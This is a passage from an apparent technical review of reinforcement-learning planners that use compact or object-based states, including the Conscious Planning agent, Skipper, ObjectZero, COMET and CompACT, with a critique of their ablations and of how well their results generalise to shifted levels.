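|---|---|
| L_TD (temporal difference) | The gap between the estimated value of an action and a target built from the observed reward and the estimated value of the next state |
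| L_dyn (dynamics) | The squared distance between the predicted next latent state and the encoding of the real next observation |
| L_r (reward) | The gap between the predicted and observed reward |
| L_ω (termination) | Errors in predicting whether the episode ends |

The four losses have similar magnitudes, so Zhao and colleagues simply add them without weights.

The dynamics loss alone would not be enough to train the encoder. If the encoder gave every cell the same features in every state, the agent could predict the next state perfectly, but the latent state would be useless. The other losses prevent this, because the agent cannot predict rewards, terminations or values from a constant. No loss requires the agent to reconstruct the observation, so the encoder can drop details the agent doesn't need for any of the four predictions.

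Bengio had warned that an agent using attention to choose what to predict will choose something trivial if its only aim is to predict accurately. The CP agent avoids this problem because its selector chooses only the inputs to a prediction. The dynamics loss covers all 64 cells, so the agent cannot lower it by attending only to cells that never change.

A fifth loss trains a small network to identify the action from c and ĉ. If the bottleneck set left out the agent's cell, for example, a left turn and a right turn could look the same. This loss improved results on shifted levels, especially with small bottleneck sets. Rakelly and colleagues showed that an encoder trained only to identify actions can ignore things the agent does not control, but here the other four losses still require those things. It is less clear why the fifth loss helps, because the selector and the dynamics network both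 receive the action as an input and could pass the action's code straight into ĉ without selecting better cells.

### Five simulated steps

To choose a real action, the agent uses its model to search a tree of possible futures. Each branch is an action it could simulate next. A branch's score is the sum of the discounted rewards predicted on the path to it and the discounted value estimate for that action.

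Suppose the agent faces lava and the value estimator wrongly favours moving forward, with estimates of 0.75 for forward, 0.70 for a right turn and 0.60 for a left turn. During training, the search always simulates the branch with the highest score, so it starts with forward. The model predicts that the episode will end without a reward, and the branch's score falls to 0. The search then simulates the right turn. In the resulting state, the best action is forward, with an estimated value of 0.74, or 0.73 after discounting. This is still higher than the 0.60 for turning left, so the third simulation continues from the state after the right turn.

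After five simulated steps, the agent finds the branch with the highest score and takes the first action on the path to it, in this case probably the right turn. It then observes the real result and plans again from the beginning. The limit of five applies to the whole search, so the agent can explore one path to a depth of five or several paths less deeply. It can't simulate every sequence of two moves, because that would take 3 + 9 = 12 steps.

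On shifted levels, the value estimates were a poor guide to which branches to explore, so Zhao and colleagues replaced this best-first search with a random one. The random search picks the next branch to simulate at random, but the agent still chooses the branch with the highest score at the end.

Errors also accumulate as the search goes deeper, because each simulated step starts from the previous prediction. The model predicts a single next state, so it cannot represent a move that fails half the time. Replanning at every step takes a lot of computation, which Zhao notes could be prohibitive for an agent that has to react quickly.

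### Where the restriction applies

The bottleneck affects some parts of the agent and not others.

| Part of the agent | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Selector | All 64 cells and the action |
| Dynamics network | The bottleneck set and the action |
| Reward and termination network | The bottleneck set before and after the move, and the action |
| Writing back | Each cell separately, the predicted bottleneck set and the action |
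| Value estimator | All 64 cells |

Zhao gives two reasons for leaving the value estimator unrestricted. First, a value depends on future interactions, which can involve many cells that do not matter for the current move. On the lava grid, for instance, the value depends on whether there is a safe path to the goal, and a lava cell several moves away can block that path. Second, the value estimator averages over the cells before producing its output, so it can learn to ignore irrelevant ones without an explicit bottleneck.

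The bottleneck therefore protects only part of each decision. The agent starts on the opposite edge from the goal, at least seven forward moves away, so a five-step search from the start cannot reach it. Until the goal is within five steps, no branch contains a correctly predicted reward. The model can rule out moves that lead into lava, but the choice between the remaining branches depends on the value estimates. On a transposed level, those estimates come from a network that reads all 64 cells in an arrangement it has never seen.

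## What the object-selecting planner's experiments show

The Conscious Planning (CP) agent limits what its transition model can use, but its value estimator uses the whole level. A good score on unfamiliar levels could therefore come from this limit, from looking ahead before each move, or from dividing the level into cells. Zhao and colleagues compared the agent with six others, each leaving out or changing some of these parts.

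### Transposed levels and six comparisons

Zhao and colleagues trained each agent for 2.5 million steps on left-to-right levels with a lava density (the difficulty parameter) of 0.35, using a new level for every episode. They point out that memorising where to go on a fixed level is far easier than reasoning about what each move will do. They tested snapshots of the agents zero-shot on transposed levels with densities of 0.25, 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. They ran every agent with 20 random seeds and report 95% confidence intervals.

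At a density of 0.35, the transposed levels differed from the training levels only in orientation. At the other three densities, they differed in density too. Because the supply of training levels was unlimited, a poor score on transposed levels cannot come from memorising a small set of levels, as it can in Procgen. Training and transposed levels barely overlap, since a level fits both designs only if the agent and the goal start in diagonally opposite corners and no lava touches the border.

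| Agent | How it differs from CP |
|---|---|
| No bottleneck | Its model predicts from all 64 cells, without selecting any |
| No planning | It has the same encoder and value estimator but no model |
| Background planning, learned model | It uses a model only to generate extra training data |
| Background planning, true model | As above, but with the real rules instead of a learned model |
| Model first, then frozen | It trains the encoder and model on a million random steps, freezes them, then learns values |
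| Vectorised state | Its latent state is one vector of 256 numbers, with no bottleneck |

The agent without a bottleneck is the most useful comparison because it shares CP's encoder, value estimator and style of planning. In the study's code, *CP*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues also turn on the same extra loss for both agents, which trains the model to identify the action, so that loss does not explain the difference between them.

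### Equal in training, unequal at test

On left-to-right levels, CP with k = 8, the agent without a bottleneck and the agent without planning all reached optimal success rates, with overlapping confidence intervals. On transposed levels, CP did clearly better than the agent without a bottleneck at all four densities. Since these two agents performed similarly in training, the bottleneck must have narrowed the generalisation gap by raising the test score.

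The planner's experiments combine a zero-shot test, a real shift in the tasks and a baseline that differs in little besides the bottleneck, which few other bottleneck experiments do. It is harder to tell how large the gain is, because Zhao plots the success rates as curves and gives no table of final values. At a density of 0.35, the plots' vertical axes end at around 60%, so even the best agent must have failed on a large share of transposed levels.

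Zhao and colleagues also chose networks only just large enough to perform well, to make it easier to isolate what influenced the agents' behaviour. A small model that has to predict all 64 cells from all 64 cells may run out of capacity sooner than one that works on a selection. There is some evidence of this, since when the models received the raw integers of each cell as input, the one without a bottleneck needed an added hidden layer to capture the dynamics, while the one with a bottleneck did not. Some of CP's advantage might therefore disappear with larger networks, which the study did not try.

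### How many objects to select

Zhao and colleagues varied k, the number of vectors in the bottleneck set. On transposed levels, agents with k set to 4 or 8 did about equally well and better than those with 2 or 16, but every agent with a bottleneck did better than the agent without one.

The drop from 8 to 16 fits the hypothesis that loosening a bottleneck reduces its advantage. But the agent with k = 16 also generalised better than the one without a bottleneck, which is puzzling because 16 queries can easily cover the whole grid together. The agent may have learned to concentrate on a few cells anyway, or the gain may come partly from other features of the design, such as the write-back step, which lets a cell remain unaffected by a move. An agent with the same steps but room for all 64 vectors would have helped to separate these explanations.

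A second ablation tests exclusion more directly. Zhao replaced the semi-hard selection with ordinary soft attention, which gives every cell some weight. The dynamics network still received the same number of vectors, but success on transposed levels fell for both k = 4 and k = 8. So excluding irrelevant cells completely helps, beyond the benefit of reducing the number of vectors. On training levels, the two kinds of attention produced similarly accurate models, although the semi-hard version learned faster at first.

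The researchers also measured what share of the relevant cells the selector included. For k = 4, 8 and 16, this coverage was close to 100% from very early in training, on both familiar and transposed levels. But random selection could also produce high coverage. If the selector has eight attention heads, like the agent's self-attention layers, and any non-zero weight counts as coverage, picking cells at random would cover any given cell 87% of the time with k = 4 and more than 99.9% of the time with k = 8. Coverage also does not measure how many irrelevant cells the selector left out.

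Small bottlenecks benefited most from the action loss, although the published comparison covers only k = 4 at a lava density of 0.35. When the selector can pick only a few cells, it matters more that the agent's own cell is among them. The bottleneck worked best in combination with the action loss, much as IBAC's penalty worked well only with Selective Noise Injection.

### The model transfers better than the value estimates

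A forward move changes only two cells, so a model that predicted no change would be right about the other 62. An average error over the whole grid would hide its failure on the two that changed. Zhao split the cells into relevant ones, which either changed or had an effect on the reward or the end of the episode, and irrelevant ones. For each group, the error was the average absolute difference between the predicted and real features, divided by the average size of the real features.

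On training levels, CP's error on irrelevant cells fell very quickly, and the rest of training went to improving its predictions for relevant cells. The models with a bottleneck learned about as fast as the one without, so learning what to select slowed training little. Bottleneck size affected how accurately the model predicted the next state but did not significantly affect its predictions of reward and termination.

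On transposed levels, the researchers compared the states that CP simulated along its chosen path with the states that the true rules would have produced. The accumulated error kept falling until the end of training, with no sign of overfitting. The hypothesis predicts this for a model that uses only a few cells at a time. However, the published curves for transposed levels cover only CP and not the agent without a bottleneck, so they cannot show that the bottleneck made the model transfer.

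The value estimates did not transfer as well. The gridworlds are small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could check whether each action was optimal. On training levels, CP and the agent without planning both chose well, though the agent without planning was slightly better. On transposed levels, action quality deteriorated or showed signs of overfitting for the agent without planning and for CP when its value estimates guided the search. Only CP with a random search kept choosing well.

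### Why a random search did better

The random search beat the value-guided search by a significant margin on transposed levels, for k = 4, 8 and 16. Poor value estimates could cause this. In training, the goal was always on the left or right edge, so the estimates might still favour moves to the right when, for example, the goal is three cells below the agent. A value-guided search may then spend all five simulated steps going right and never find the goal. A random search sometimes simulates the correct moves, and a predicted reward close to 1 then outweighs most mistaken estimates.

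A random search has gaps of its own. If it picks evenly among the open branches and no branch ends early, the chance that it leaves a particular first move unexamined is

(2/3) × (4/5) × (6/7) × (8/9) × (10/11) ≈ 0.37

The agent then has to rely on the value estimate for that move, and it also uses value estimates to compare the ends of all the other branches. The random search therefore reduces the influence of the value estimates but does not eliminate it.

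Randomness may have helped for a simpler reason. An agent with poor value estimates can get stuck, for example by turning left and right in the same cell until the episode runs out. With a random search, it can make a different decision each time it returns to the same state, and so escape. Apart from this, the agents took a random action only about once in 1,000 steps at test. Cobbe and colleagues found that more random actions improved generalisation in CoinRun, and the same could be true here. Adding a few random actions to the value-guided agent would have tested this.

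### Switching planning off

Zhao and colleagues measured how much planning helps at test time by switching it off in agents that had trained with it. These agents then chose whichever action had the highest value estimate. They did worse on transposed levels than with planning on, but still better than the agent that had never planned.

The gain therefore has at least two parts. One comes from looking ahead at test time, and the other was already present in the encoder and value estimator. Zhao concludes that planning during training improved both of these components. But unlike the agent that never planned, the agents that planned during training had encoders that also learned from the model's losses, and their planning changed which states they visited. An agent trained with the model's losses but without looking ahead would show whether planning itself contributed to the second part of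 the gain.

The researchers also varied the number of simulated steps for CP with k = 8, using the same number in training and at test. On transposed levels with a density of 0.35, CP succeeded most often with five steps. Planning with fewer steps adds little to the value estimates, and the model's errors accumulate over more steps. The comparison covered only up to about six steps, so it provides little evidence about much deeper searches.

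Zhao and colleagues then used five steps in all their other experiments. They had therefore chosen the step budget using the agent with a bottleneck, on one of the final test distributions. The best budget for the agent without a bottleneck might be different. Choosing it this way could exaggerate CP's lead somewhat, but is unlikely to explain an advantage that appeared at every bottleneck size.

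### Why a perfect model did not help in the background

The agent that used background planning with a learned model did badly even on training levels. Zhao suspects that the model produced impossible transitions early in training and that the value estimator never recovered. The model had the same architecture as CP's, including the bottleneck, but predicted raw observations instead of latent states. So a bottleneck inside the model was not enough to make this form of planning work.

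When the true rules replaced the learned model, the agent quickly mastered the training levels, but on transposed levels it did not do significantly better than the agent without planning. Zhao and colleagues had expected this of background planning, and they treat the result as an upper limit for Dyna-style methods.

That conclusion seems too broad. According to the thesis, the agent takes a batch of stored transitions, feeds their observations and actions to the model, and trains on the predicted outcomes as a second batch. The rules in these levels are deterministic, so the true model's predictions match the stored outcomes and the second batch repeats the first. A Dyna agent could instead use the true model to try new actions in stored states, or to simulate levels with other layouts. The experiment does not rule out that such an agent would do better on transposed levels.

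Comparing CP with an agent that trained its model first and then froze it shows that learning everything together improves performance. This agent had the same architecture as CP, including the bottleneck, but acted at random for its first million steps while only the encoder and the model learned. Its success rate rose later than CP's and stayed lower on training levels. Even with a million extra steps to make up for the delay, it did not match CP on transposed levels.

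Zhao's explanation is that the frozen encoder had never learned to support value estimates. Consistent with this, the model's own predictions were no less accurate without the value loss. The data may also have contributed. An agent moving at random among so much lava usually dies within a few moves, so its model would have learned mostly from states near the starting edges.

### Larger grids and different actions

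A bottleneck should be more useful on larger grids, because the number of irrelevant cells grows with the grid while the number that a move affects does not. Zhao and colleagues compared CP with k = 8, the agent without a bottleneck and the agent without planning on grids from 6 by 6 to 10 by 10. All three did similarly well on the smallest grids. As the grids grew, CP's success on unfamiliar levels declined more slowly than that of the agent without a bottleneck.

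This suggests that selection helps a model handle more objects, but larger grids are also harder in other ways. The goal is at least five forward moves away on a 6 by 6 grid and nine on a 10 by 10 grid, so a five-step search covers a smaller part of the route and the agent depends more on its value estimates. CP still had an advantage on the larger grids.

The researchers also repeated the main comparison with the set of actions that combine a turn and a move. All three agents did better than before, probably because five simulated steps now reach further, and their ranking stayed the same. The agents trained and were tested with the same set of actions, so this experiment didn't show whether they could cope with rules that change after training. The agents also performed well in tests with distracting clutter.

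### One vector instead of 64

The agent with a vectorised state performed very badly on training levels, even after 2.5 million steps on the same distribution. It concatenates the features of all the cells and compresses them into a vector of 256 numbers. Its model and value estimator are ordinary fully connected networks. The researchers tuned the sizes of these networks, but making them larger hardly helped. To confirm that the agent could learn at all, they trained it on one fixed level, which it solved.

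Zhao concludes that the agent relies on memorisation. A likely reason is that the layer that compresses the features has separate weights for each cell, so the agent has to learn the same rule about lava again for different cells. The set-based agents apply the same functions to every cell, so they can use what they learn about lava in one cell in any other.

The failure also shows that a narrow latent state does not by itself improve generalisation. The vector-based agent's state holds 256 numbers, an eighth of the 2,048 in the set-based agent's, yet only the vector-based agent failed to generalise even to new levels of the kind it was trained on.

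The study covers only three of the four possible combinations of sets and bottlenecks, which limits how far its results support a joint case for the two.

| | No bottleneck | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Set of 64 vectors | Solves training levels, weaker on transposed ones | Solves training levels, best on transposed ones |
| One vector | Fails on training levels | Not tested |

The top row shows that the bottleneck helps an agent whose state is a set. The left column shows that a set-based agent can learn levels on which this vectorised agent fails. Without the fourth combination, we can't tell whether a bottleneck would help a vectorised agent just as much or helps only when the state is already divided into objects. The two factors might also partly replace each other, so that a vectorised agent with a good bottleneck would gain less from a set-based state.

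Filling the gap is difficult because a vectorised agent would need another kind of bottleneck, such as an information penalty or discrete codes, since a selector needs separate objects to choose from. Any difference from CP could then come from the kind of bottleneck as well as the kind of state. The vectorised agent would also have to master the training levels first, because if it failed on those, its failure on transposed levels would reveal little about transfer.

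Another weakness of the left column is that its two agents differ in more than whether the state is a set. One uses attention and shares its weights across cells, while the other does neither. A vectorised agent with more shared weights might have learned the training levels. For a later planner, Zhao replaced the set-based transformer with a simpler component that looks at local regions of the grid, and checked the planner's model-free baseline on the 2021 tasks. So the original architecture is probably not the only one that can handle these levels.

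### Objects supplied by the environment

The environment presents each level as an array of cells, seen in full from above, so CP did not have to detect objects. Zhao chose these simple observations to separate the difficulty of interpreting images from the difficulty of planning.

The division also matches the rules of the game exactly, because whether a forward move is fatal depends on one cell, and that cell is one object. A photograph of a street comes with no equivalent division. If a network split one car into three objects, or merged a car with the road behind it, a selector limited to a few objects could miss relevant information or include irrelevant detail. The experiments therefore test whether selection helps once a suitable set of objects exists, but not how well it would work with slots that a network has to learn.

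In the 2025 thesis, Zhao describes the work as a proof of concept and acknowledges several limitations. All the experiments used small gridworlds. Zhao wanted to use benchmarks such as Procgen, but lacked the computing power and had trouble identifying suitable baselines. The planner simulates one basic action at a time, so the number of possible futures grows exponentially with planning depth. Zhao also concedes that decision-time planning may be more vulnerable to an inaccurate model than background planning.

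The most important limit is that the transposed levels kept every local rule, so they did not test changes in those rules. Zhao expects the method not to apply when the local dynamics are unknown or differ from those in training. For example, if lava became harmless and floor deadly, CP would select the right cell but predict the wrong result.

In the thesis's later experiments, Zhao drops the transposed levels and trains at a density of 0.4, so all four test densities differ from the training density. Most of these experiments also limit training to a fixed number of levels, often 50, which makes memorisation a possible cause of failure again.

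## Later planners with compact states: subgoals, slots and tokens

The CP agent simulates only five moves before each decision. Until the goal is within that range, it depends on value estimates, which transferred poorly to shifted levels. Later planners use compact states to search over longer routes, or to plan from images instead of ready-made cells. A compact state might help them generalise to unfamiliar situations, or just reduce the computation needed for search.

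### Planning over twelve checkpoints

Zhao, Alver and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstractions for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent called Skipper that divides a long route into short legs. It imagines a few intermediate states, called checkpoints, and plans a route through them. A separate low-level policy chooses the individual moves from one checkpoint to the next. Planning works as follows:

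1. A generator imagines 32 states that could occur on the current level.
2. A clustering algorithm keeps 12 checkpoints that are well spread out, always including the goal.
3. Learned estimators predict how many steps the low-level policy would need between each pair of checkpoints, and how much reward it would collect. Skipper removes any connection longer than 8 steps.
4. Value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, scores the routes through this small graph, and the low-level policy heads for the first checkpoint on the best one.
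5. Skipper chooses its next checkpoint when the agent arrives or when 8 steps have passed.

One version, Skipper-once, keeps the same graph for the whole episode. Another, Skipper-regen, imagines a new graph each time it replans.

The quality of the plan depends on the estimates in step 3. Zhao and colleagues prove that the estimated value of a route differs from its true value by at most about

ε_v v_max / (1−γ) + ε_γ v_max / (1−γ)²

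where v_max is the highest possible value, ε_v v_max limits the error in the reward for one leg, and ε_γ limits the error in its discount. With γ = 0.99, the second term multiplies errors in the discount by 10,000. The theorem also assumes that these errors are far smaller than (1−γ)², or 0.0001. Misjudging an eight-step leg by a single step changes its discount by about 0.009, so the theorem offers little assurance for a network that makes small mistakes.

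Skipper restricts information in two places. First, its low-level policy and estimators receive only part of the state, whereas CP left its value estimator unrestricted. Top-k attention picks four windows of 8 by 8 cells from a 12 by 12 grid. This limit is loose, like CP's, because four windows, one in each corner, could cover the whole grid. The researchers chose the window size because their model-free agent could solve and generalise across 8 by 8 levels but not larger ones.

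Second, Skipper describes each checkpoint with six bits. The generator separates a state into a context, such as the map of the level, and a partial description, such as the agent's position. During training, the generator has to take the context from a different state in the same episode, so the partial description only needs to hold what changes within an episode. Six bits give 64 codes, but the grid has 144 cells, so some cells must share a code. Skipper treats a checkpoint as reached when the codes match, so it may sometimes count the wrong cell as an arrival.

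### Results by number of training levels

The researchers trained each agent for 1.5 million steps on levels with a lava density of 0.4, then tested it zero-shot at CP's four test densities, from 0.25 to 0.55. In training, the agent could start anywhere on the grid, while in the tests it always started on the opposite side from the goal. The number of training levels ranged from 1 to 100, and in one further setting every episode used a new level.

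The paper shows success rates only as curves, but it also gives significance tests based on 20 runs per agent. The next table counts the test densities at which Skipper significantly outperformed the model-free agent and 20 runs were enough for a reliable comparison.

| Training levels | Skipper-once | Skipper-regen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 5, 25, 50 or 100 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| A new level every episode | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

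With only one training level, Skipper did poorly even on that level, because the generator cannot learn to separate the map from the agent's position if the map never changes. It had a clear advantage with 5 to 100 levels, but the model-free agent performed similarly with unlimited levels.

All the agents faced the same change in lava density, and the model-free agent handled it about as well as Skipper once it had trained on enough layouts. Skipper's main advantage was therefore that it needed fewer layouts, which is useful because a designer can rarely supply a new environment for every episode. CP's result is different because CP had an unlimited supply of training levels and still did better than its closest comparison when the levels changed orientation.

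With 25 to 100 training levels, Skipper also did better than two other planners that use subgoals: LEAP, which searches for a chain of subgoals, and Director, which trains its policies on imagined experience. LEAP's original generator could not handle even a few training levels, so the researchers replaced both the generator and the distance estimator with Skipper's versions. Director did better on its training levels when walls replaced the lava, which let it collect longer episodes, but it still generalised poorly.

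### Which parts of Skipper helped

To test the selection, Zhao and colleagues replaced it in Skipper-once with a fully connected network that takes the whole state as input, flattened into one vector. With 50 training levels, this version learned more slowly and generalised significantly worse.

The ablation changes weight sharing as well as the amount of information. As in CP's comparison with a vectorised agent, the fully connected network has separate weights for every cell, while the windows let Skipper apply what it learns in one part of the grid to another. A version that kept the windows but let the policy use all of them would have isolated the effect of leaving some windows out.

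The selection also does not explain Skipper's lead over the model-free agent, which has the same base architecture, including a component for local perception. Planning is the obvious difference between the two agents, but it may not explain the lead either. In another ablation, a version of Skipper that always headed straight for the goal, ignoring the other checkpoints, learned more slowly but later caught up, which suggests that the checkpoints mainly made learning faster.

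The way Skipper trains its low-level policy may explain more of the lead. After each episode, Skipper copies every transition four times and gives each copy a new target, chosen at random from the states in that episode. The policy therefore practises reaching many destinations on each of its 50 layouts, while the model-free agent learns only to reach the goal. Training a model-free agent with the same relabelling would have tested this explanation.

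A smaller graph did not improve generalisation either. Skipper-once did well with any number of checkpoints above six, and the researchers used 12 to keep computation low. The choice of checkpoints mattered more than their number. Graphs of 12 checkpoints pruned from 32 gave better and more stable results than graphs of 12 taken directly from the generator.

### Imagined states that the agent cannot reach

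The generator produces a checkpoint by choosing random values for the six binary variables and combining them with the map. Some combinations describe states that can never occur, such as the agent standing on a patch of floor completely surrounded by lava. The distance estimator learned only from states the agent had visited, so its estimates for impossible states can be badly wrong.

In one run, the estimator placed an unreachable checkpoint very close to every other state. The planner then used this checkpoint as a shortcut and estimated that it could reach a goal at least 17 steps away in 2.2 steps. Planners are especially vulnerable to such errors because searching for the shortest route favours the distances that the estimator has underestimated most. Denser test levels probably contain more enclosed cells, which would make the problem worse.

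Zhao and colleagues proposed a simple correction, which was to train the distance estimator on checkpoints from the generator as well, including impossible ones. The agent never reaches an impossible checkpoint, so the estimated distance to it grows to the maximum and the planner avoids it. With this correction, Skipper-once almost never chose an unreachable target and did better on its training levels. LEAP, which had often planned through unreachable subgoals, generalised significantly better.

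*Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (2024) develops this into a separate check. An evaluator estimates whether the agent can reach each imagined target from its current state, and the planner discards targets estimated to be unreachable. The paper distinguishes permanently unreachable targets from temporarily unreachable ones. For example, after the agent goes through a one-way door, the first room still exists, but the agent cannot return to it. A target can also stand for a set of states, only some of which are reachable.

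The evaluator can make the same mistakes as the estimator it is meant to correct. If it trains only on targets the agent eventually reached, it has no examples to reject, and more training of the same kind does not help. It also needs examples of unreachable targets. If the evaluator works, the agent loses only the computation needed to generate and reject imagined targets. In the 2025 thesis, Zhao reports that such an evaluator significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.

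Skipper can jump to any state that its compact code can represent. This shortens the search, but Skipper then needs a separate way to tell which of those states are possible. CP does not need one because it simulates one move at a time from a real state.

### Tree search over slots

Skipper and CP receive a grid of cells. ObjectZero, the agent in *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and Panov, 2026), plans from images, so it first has to find the objects. A slot encoder learns from frames of a randomly moving robot to divide images into objects. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the rest of the agent on the slots it produces.

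ObjectZero plans with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many action sequences and spends more of its simulations on the actions that look most promising. To simulate one action a, the model updates each slot sᵢ using the slot itself, the action and its interactions with all the other slots:

next sᵢ = node( sᵢ, a, Σ edge(sᵢ, sⱼ, a) )

where the sum covers every other slot j, and "node" and "edge" are small learned networks. To keep track of which slot belongs to which object, the encoder starts each slot from its value in the previous frame.

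The slots compress the image, but ObjectZero does not select among them, so the computation grows with the square of the number of slots.

The researchers tested ObjectZero on two robot tasks. In Object Reaching, a robot finger has to touch a target before any other object. In Block Lifting, an arm has to pick up a cube. The most relevant comparison is with EfficientZeroV2, the planner ObjectZero is based on, which encodes the whole image without dividing it into objects. The two performed about equally well on both tasks, averaged over three runs. ObjectZero did better than the model-free agents that used slots, and slightly better on Block Lifting than DreamerV3, which also encodes the whole image.

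These results show that tree search can work with learned slots. They provide no evidence that slots improved generalisation, because ObjectZero was trained and tested on the same tasks and only matched EfficientZeroV2 on them.

### Choosing which slots matter

Vakhitov, Ugadiarov and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Object-Centric Models for Planning with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, added a form of selection in a second agent, COMET, which gives each slot a relevance score α between 0 and 1. The policy and value networks multiply their attention to each slot by that slot's score, then rescale the weights. If two slots would otherwise receive equal attention, one with a score of 0.9 counts nine times as much as one with a score of 0.1. The researchers call these "causality scores" but caution that they are learned weights and do not identify causes.

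COMET concentrates its policy and value on a few slots while its transition model uses them all, which is almost the reverse of CP. COMET's selection is also soft, so a slot with a low score still has some influence. In CP's ablation, soft selection generalised worse than semi-hard selection.

COMET's handling of actions shows how a bottleneck can hurt performance. COMET is based on the planner UniZero, in which a single vector for the action carries all the information needed to predict the next state. An agent that used this design with slots performed poorly, because one vector had to carry the information needed to predict every object. COMET instead combines the action with each slot separately, so that each object has its own vector.

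The researchers compared COMET with several agents that use slots and with UniZero, which does not. The paper explains the results on seven of the eight tasks.

| Task | COMET's result | Explanation in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Object Goal, Object Comparison, Property Comparison | Better than the other agents | One target among irrelevant objects, in simple images |
| Object Interaction | About level | The agent has to push one object with another, a longer chain of effects than the scores capture |
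| Defend the Line (a shooting game) | About level | Most objects are relevant |
| Cube Pushing, Block Lifting | Moderate | The encoder sometimes merges the cube with the background |

COMET did best when most objects were irrelevant, which is consistent with the case for selection. But the experiments do not include a version of COMET without the relevance scores, so the slots or another part of the design could explain this result. The scores were also sometimes wrong, as in Defend the Line, where the value network gave a high score to part of the background.

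Averaged across all eight tasks, COMET scored highest early in training. Part of its lead over UniZero may come from extra data. For the five simplest tasks, COMET used a slot encoder pretrained on a million images, while most of the experiments allowed 500,000 steps for learning the task. It is fairer to compare COMET with the other slot-based agents that used the same encoders.

COMET learned faster, but its tests used the same tasks as its training, so the results are not evidence of better generalisation. Its search did not need less computation either. COMET runs 50 simulations per decision, and the computation for attention again grows with the square of the number of slots. The published results for ObjectZero and COMET do not compare different numbers of slots on the same task, so they do not show whether fewer slots would help.

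### Slot quality and robustness

The merged cube in COMET's experiments suggests that a planner needs slots that separate objects properly. *Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tested this directly and also tested planning on changed scenes. In its main task, PushT, a circular agent must push a T-shaped block into a target position. In the other, OGBench-Cube, a robot arm moves a cube.

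The planner SlotContrast-WM first passes an image through DINOv3, a frozen network that has already learned general visual features, to get 256 vectors of 384 numbers. For PushT, the slot encoder reduces these 98,304 numbers to 512, in four slots of 128. For OGBench-Cube, it uses three slots. The planner compares many action sequences and picks the one whose predicted slots are closest to those of a goal image.

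The researchers took slot encoders from different stages of training and trained a planner on each, keeping the rest of the design the same. On PushT, the planner's success rose with the quality of the slots, with a correlation of 0.96 for a measure of how well the slots separate objects and 0.94 for a measure of how accurately they outline them. The benefit levelled off once the slots were good. An encoder trained for longer may also capture positions more precisely, so the correlation does not prove that separating the objects caused the gain.

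On OGBench-Cube, success levelled off much earlier. The large robot arm dominates both quality measures, while the cube, which matters most for the task, is small. An encoder can therefore score well even if it represents the cube badly.

A further experiment hid one or two of the four slots during training and trained the model to predict them from the rest, which is supposed to teach it how objects affect each other. Some versions also received readings of the agent's position and movement. The table shows success rates on PushT, in per cent. VideoSAUR is an older encoder whose slots often split objects or mix them with the background.

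| Encoder | Own-movement readings | No slots hidden | One hidden | Two hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SlotContrast | Yes | 85.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| SlotContrast | No | 84.7 | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| VideoSAUR | Yes | 73.3 | 85.3 | 83.3 |
| VideoSAUR | No | 74.7 | 52.0 | 49.3 |

Hiding slots helped only when the slots were poor and the model had the extra readings. With good slots and no readings, hiding two slots cut success by more than half. CP's selector learns which cells an action depends on, whereas hiding slots can remove the object the model needs. With only four slots, there is also little irrelevant information to remove.

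### Changed colours, cameras and shapes

For the robustness tests, Nazirjonov and colleagues trained each model on one appearance of the scene, then changed one feature at a time. Unlike the agents in the DRIBO, REPDIB and ROUSER tests, the planner was trained without such variation, although DINOv3 had been trained on many other images.

The paper compares SlotContrast-WM with two planners that do not use slots. DINO-WM uses features from the frozen network DINOv2 and predicts the vectors for all image patches. LeWM trains its own encoder from scratch and represents the whole scene with a single vector. The paper plots the success rates under each change.

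| Change | SlotContrast-WM | DINO-WM | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT: colours of objects | Highest success | Moderate drop | Collapses |
| PushT: background colour | Difficult | Difficult | Worst affected |
| PushT: shapes of objects | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Cube: colour and size of objects | Little change | Little change | Fairly robust |
| Cube: background colour, camera angle | Little change | Little change | Close to random |

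SlotContrast-WM was the most robust overall, but DINO-WM was nearly as robust, even though it keeps a separate vector for every patch. LeWM compresses the whole scene into one vector and was by far the least robust. State size therefore does not explain the ranking. The researchers conclude that the pretrained features were probably the main source of robustness. This fits Träuble and colleagues' finding that the encoder's behaviour on unfamiliar images predicts the policy's success.

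The slots may have helped a little on PushT, but SlotContrast-WM used features from DINOv3 and DINO-WM used the older DINOv2, so some of the difference could come from the newer network. Differences are also harder to detect on OGBench-Cube, where a random policy succeeds 48% of the time because the task checks only the cube's final position. SlotContrast-WM succeeded 72.7% of the time on the familiar scene.

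All three models failed when the objects changed shape. The researchers attribute this to contact dynamics, since an L-shaped block moves differently from a T-shaped one when pushed. A slot encoder that has seen only T-shaped blocks might also represent the new shape badly, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. Either way, dividing the scene into objects did not help the model predict how an unfamiliar object would move.

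### Eight or sixteen tokens per image

*Planning in 8 Tokens* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) compresses images further, with the explicit aim of making planning faster. Many world models represent an image as hundreds of tokens, each a vector or symbol, and predicting that many with attention takes a lot of computation. The paper's encoder, CompACT, uses only 8 or 16.

CompACT also starts from frozen DINOv3 features. It uses 8 or 16 learned queries to gather information from them, and each query produces a token of six numbers. CompACT then rounds three of the numbers to 8 levels each and the other three to 5 levels each. A token can take 8³ × 5³ = 64,000 values, or about 16 bits, so an image takes about 128 or 256 bits. This discrete code puts a strict limit on how much information the tokens can hold, unlike slots, which hold continuous numbers.

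A second network turns the tokens back into an image, generating plausible detail, such as textures and shadows, to match the content that the tokens encode. The encoder learns to produce tokens that help with this reconstruction. Its training uses no rewards or goals, so it doesn't directly favour information that matters for planning.

The main test is navigation with a wheeled robot's camera. Given current and goal images, the planner samples 80 possible movements over two seconds, simulates each three times, and keeps the one that ends closest to the goal. The error measures how far the planned path deviates from the recorded one. RECON and SCAND are two sets of recorded journeys. The time is for planning one path on a single graphics card.

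| Encoder | Tokens per image | Error on RECON | Error on SCAND | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 784 | **1.262** | **1.065** | 178.78 |
| FlexTok | 64 | 1.484 | 1.578 | 16.68 |
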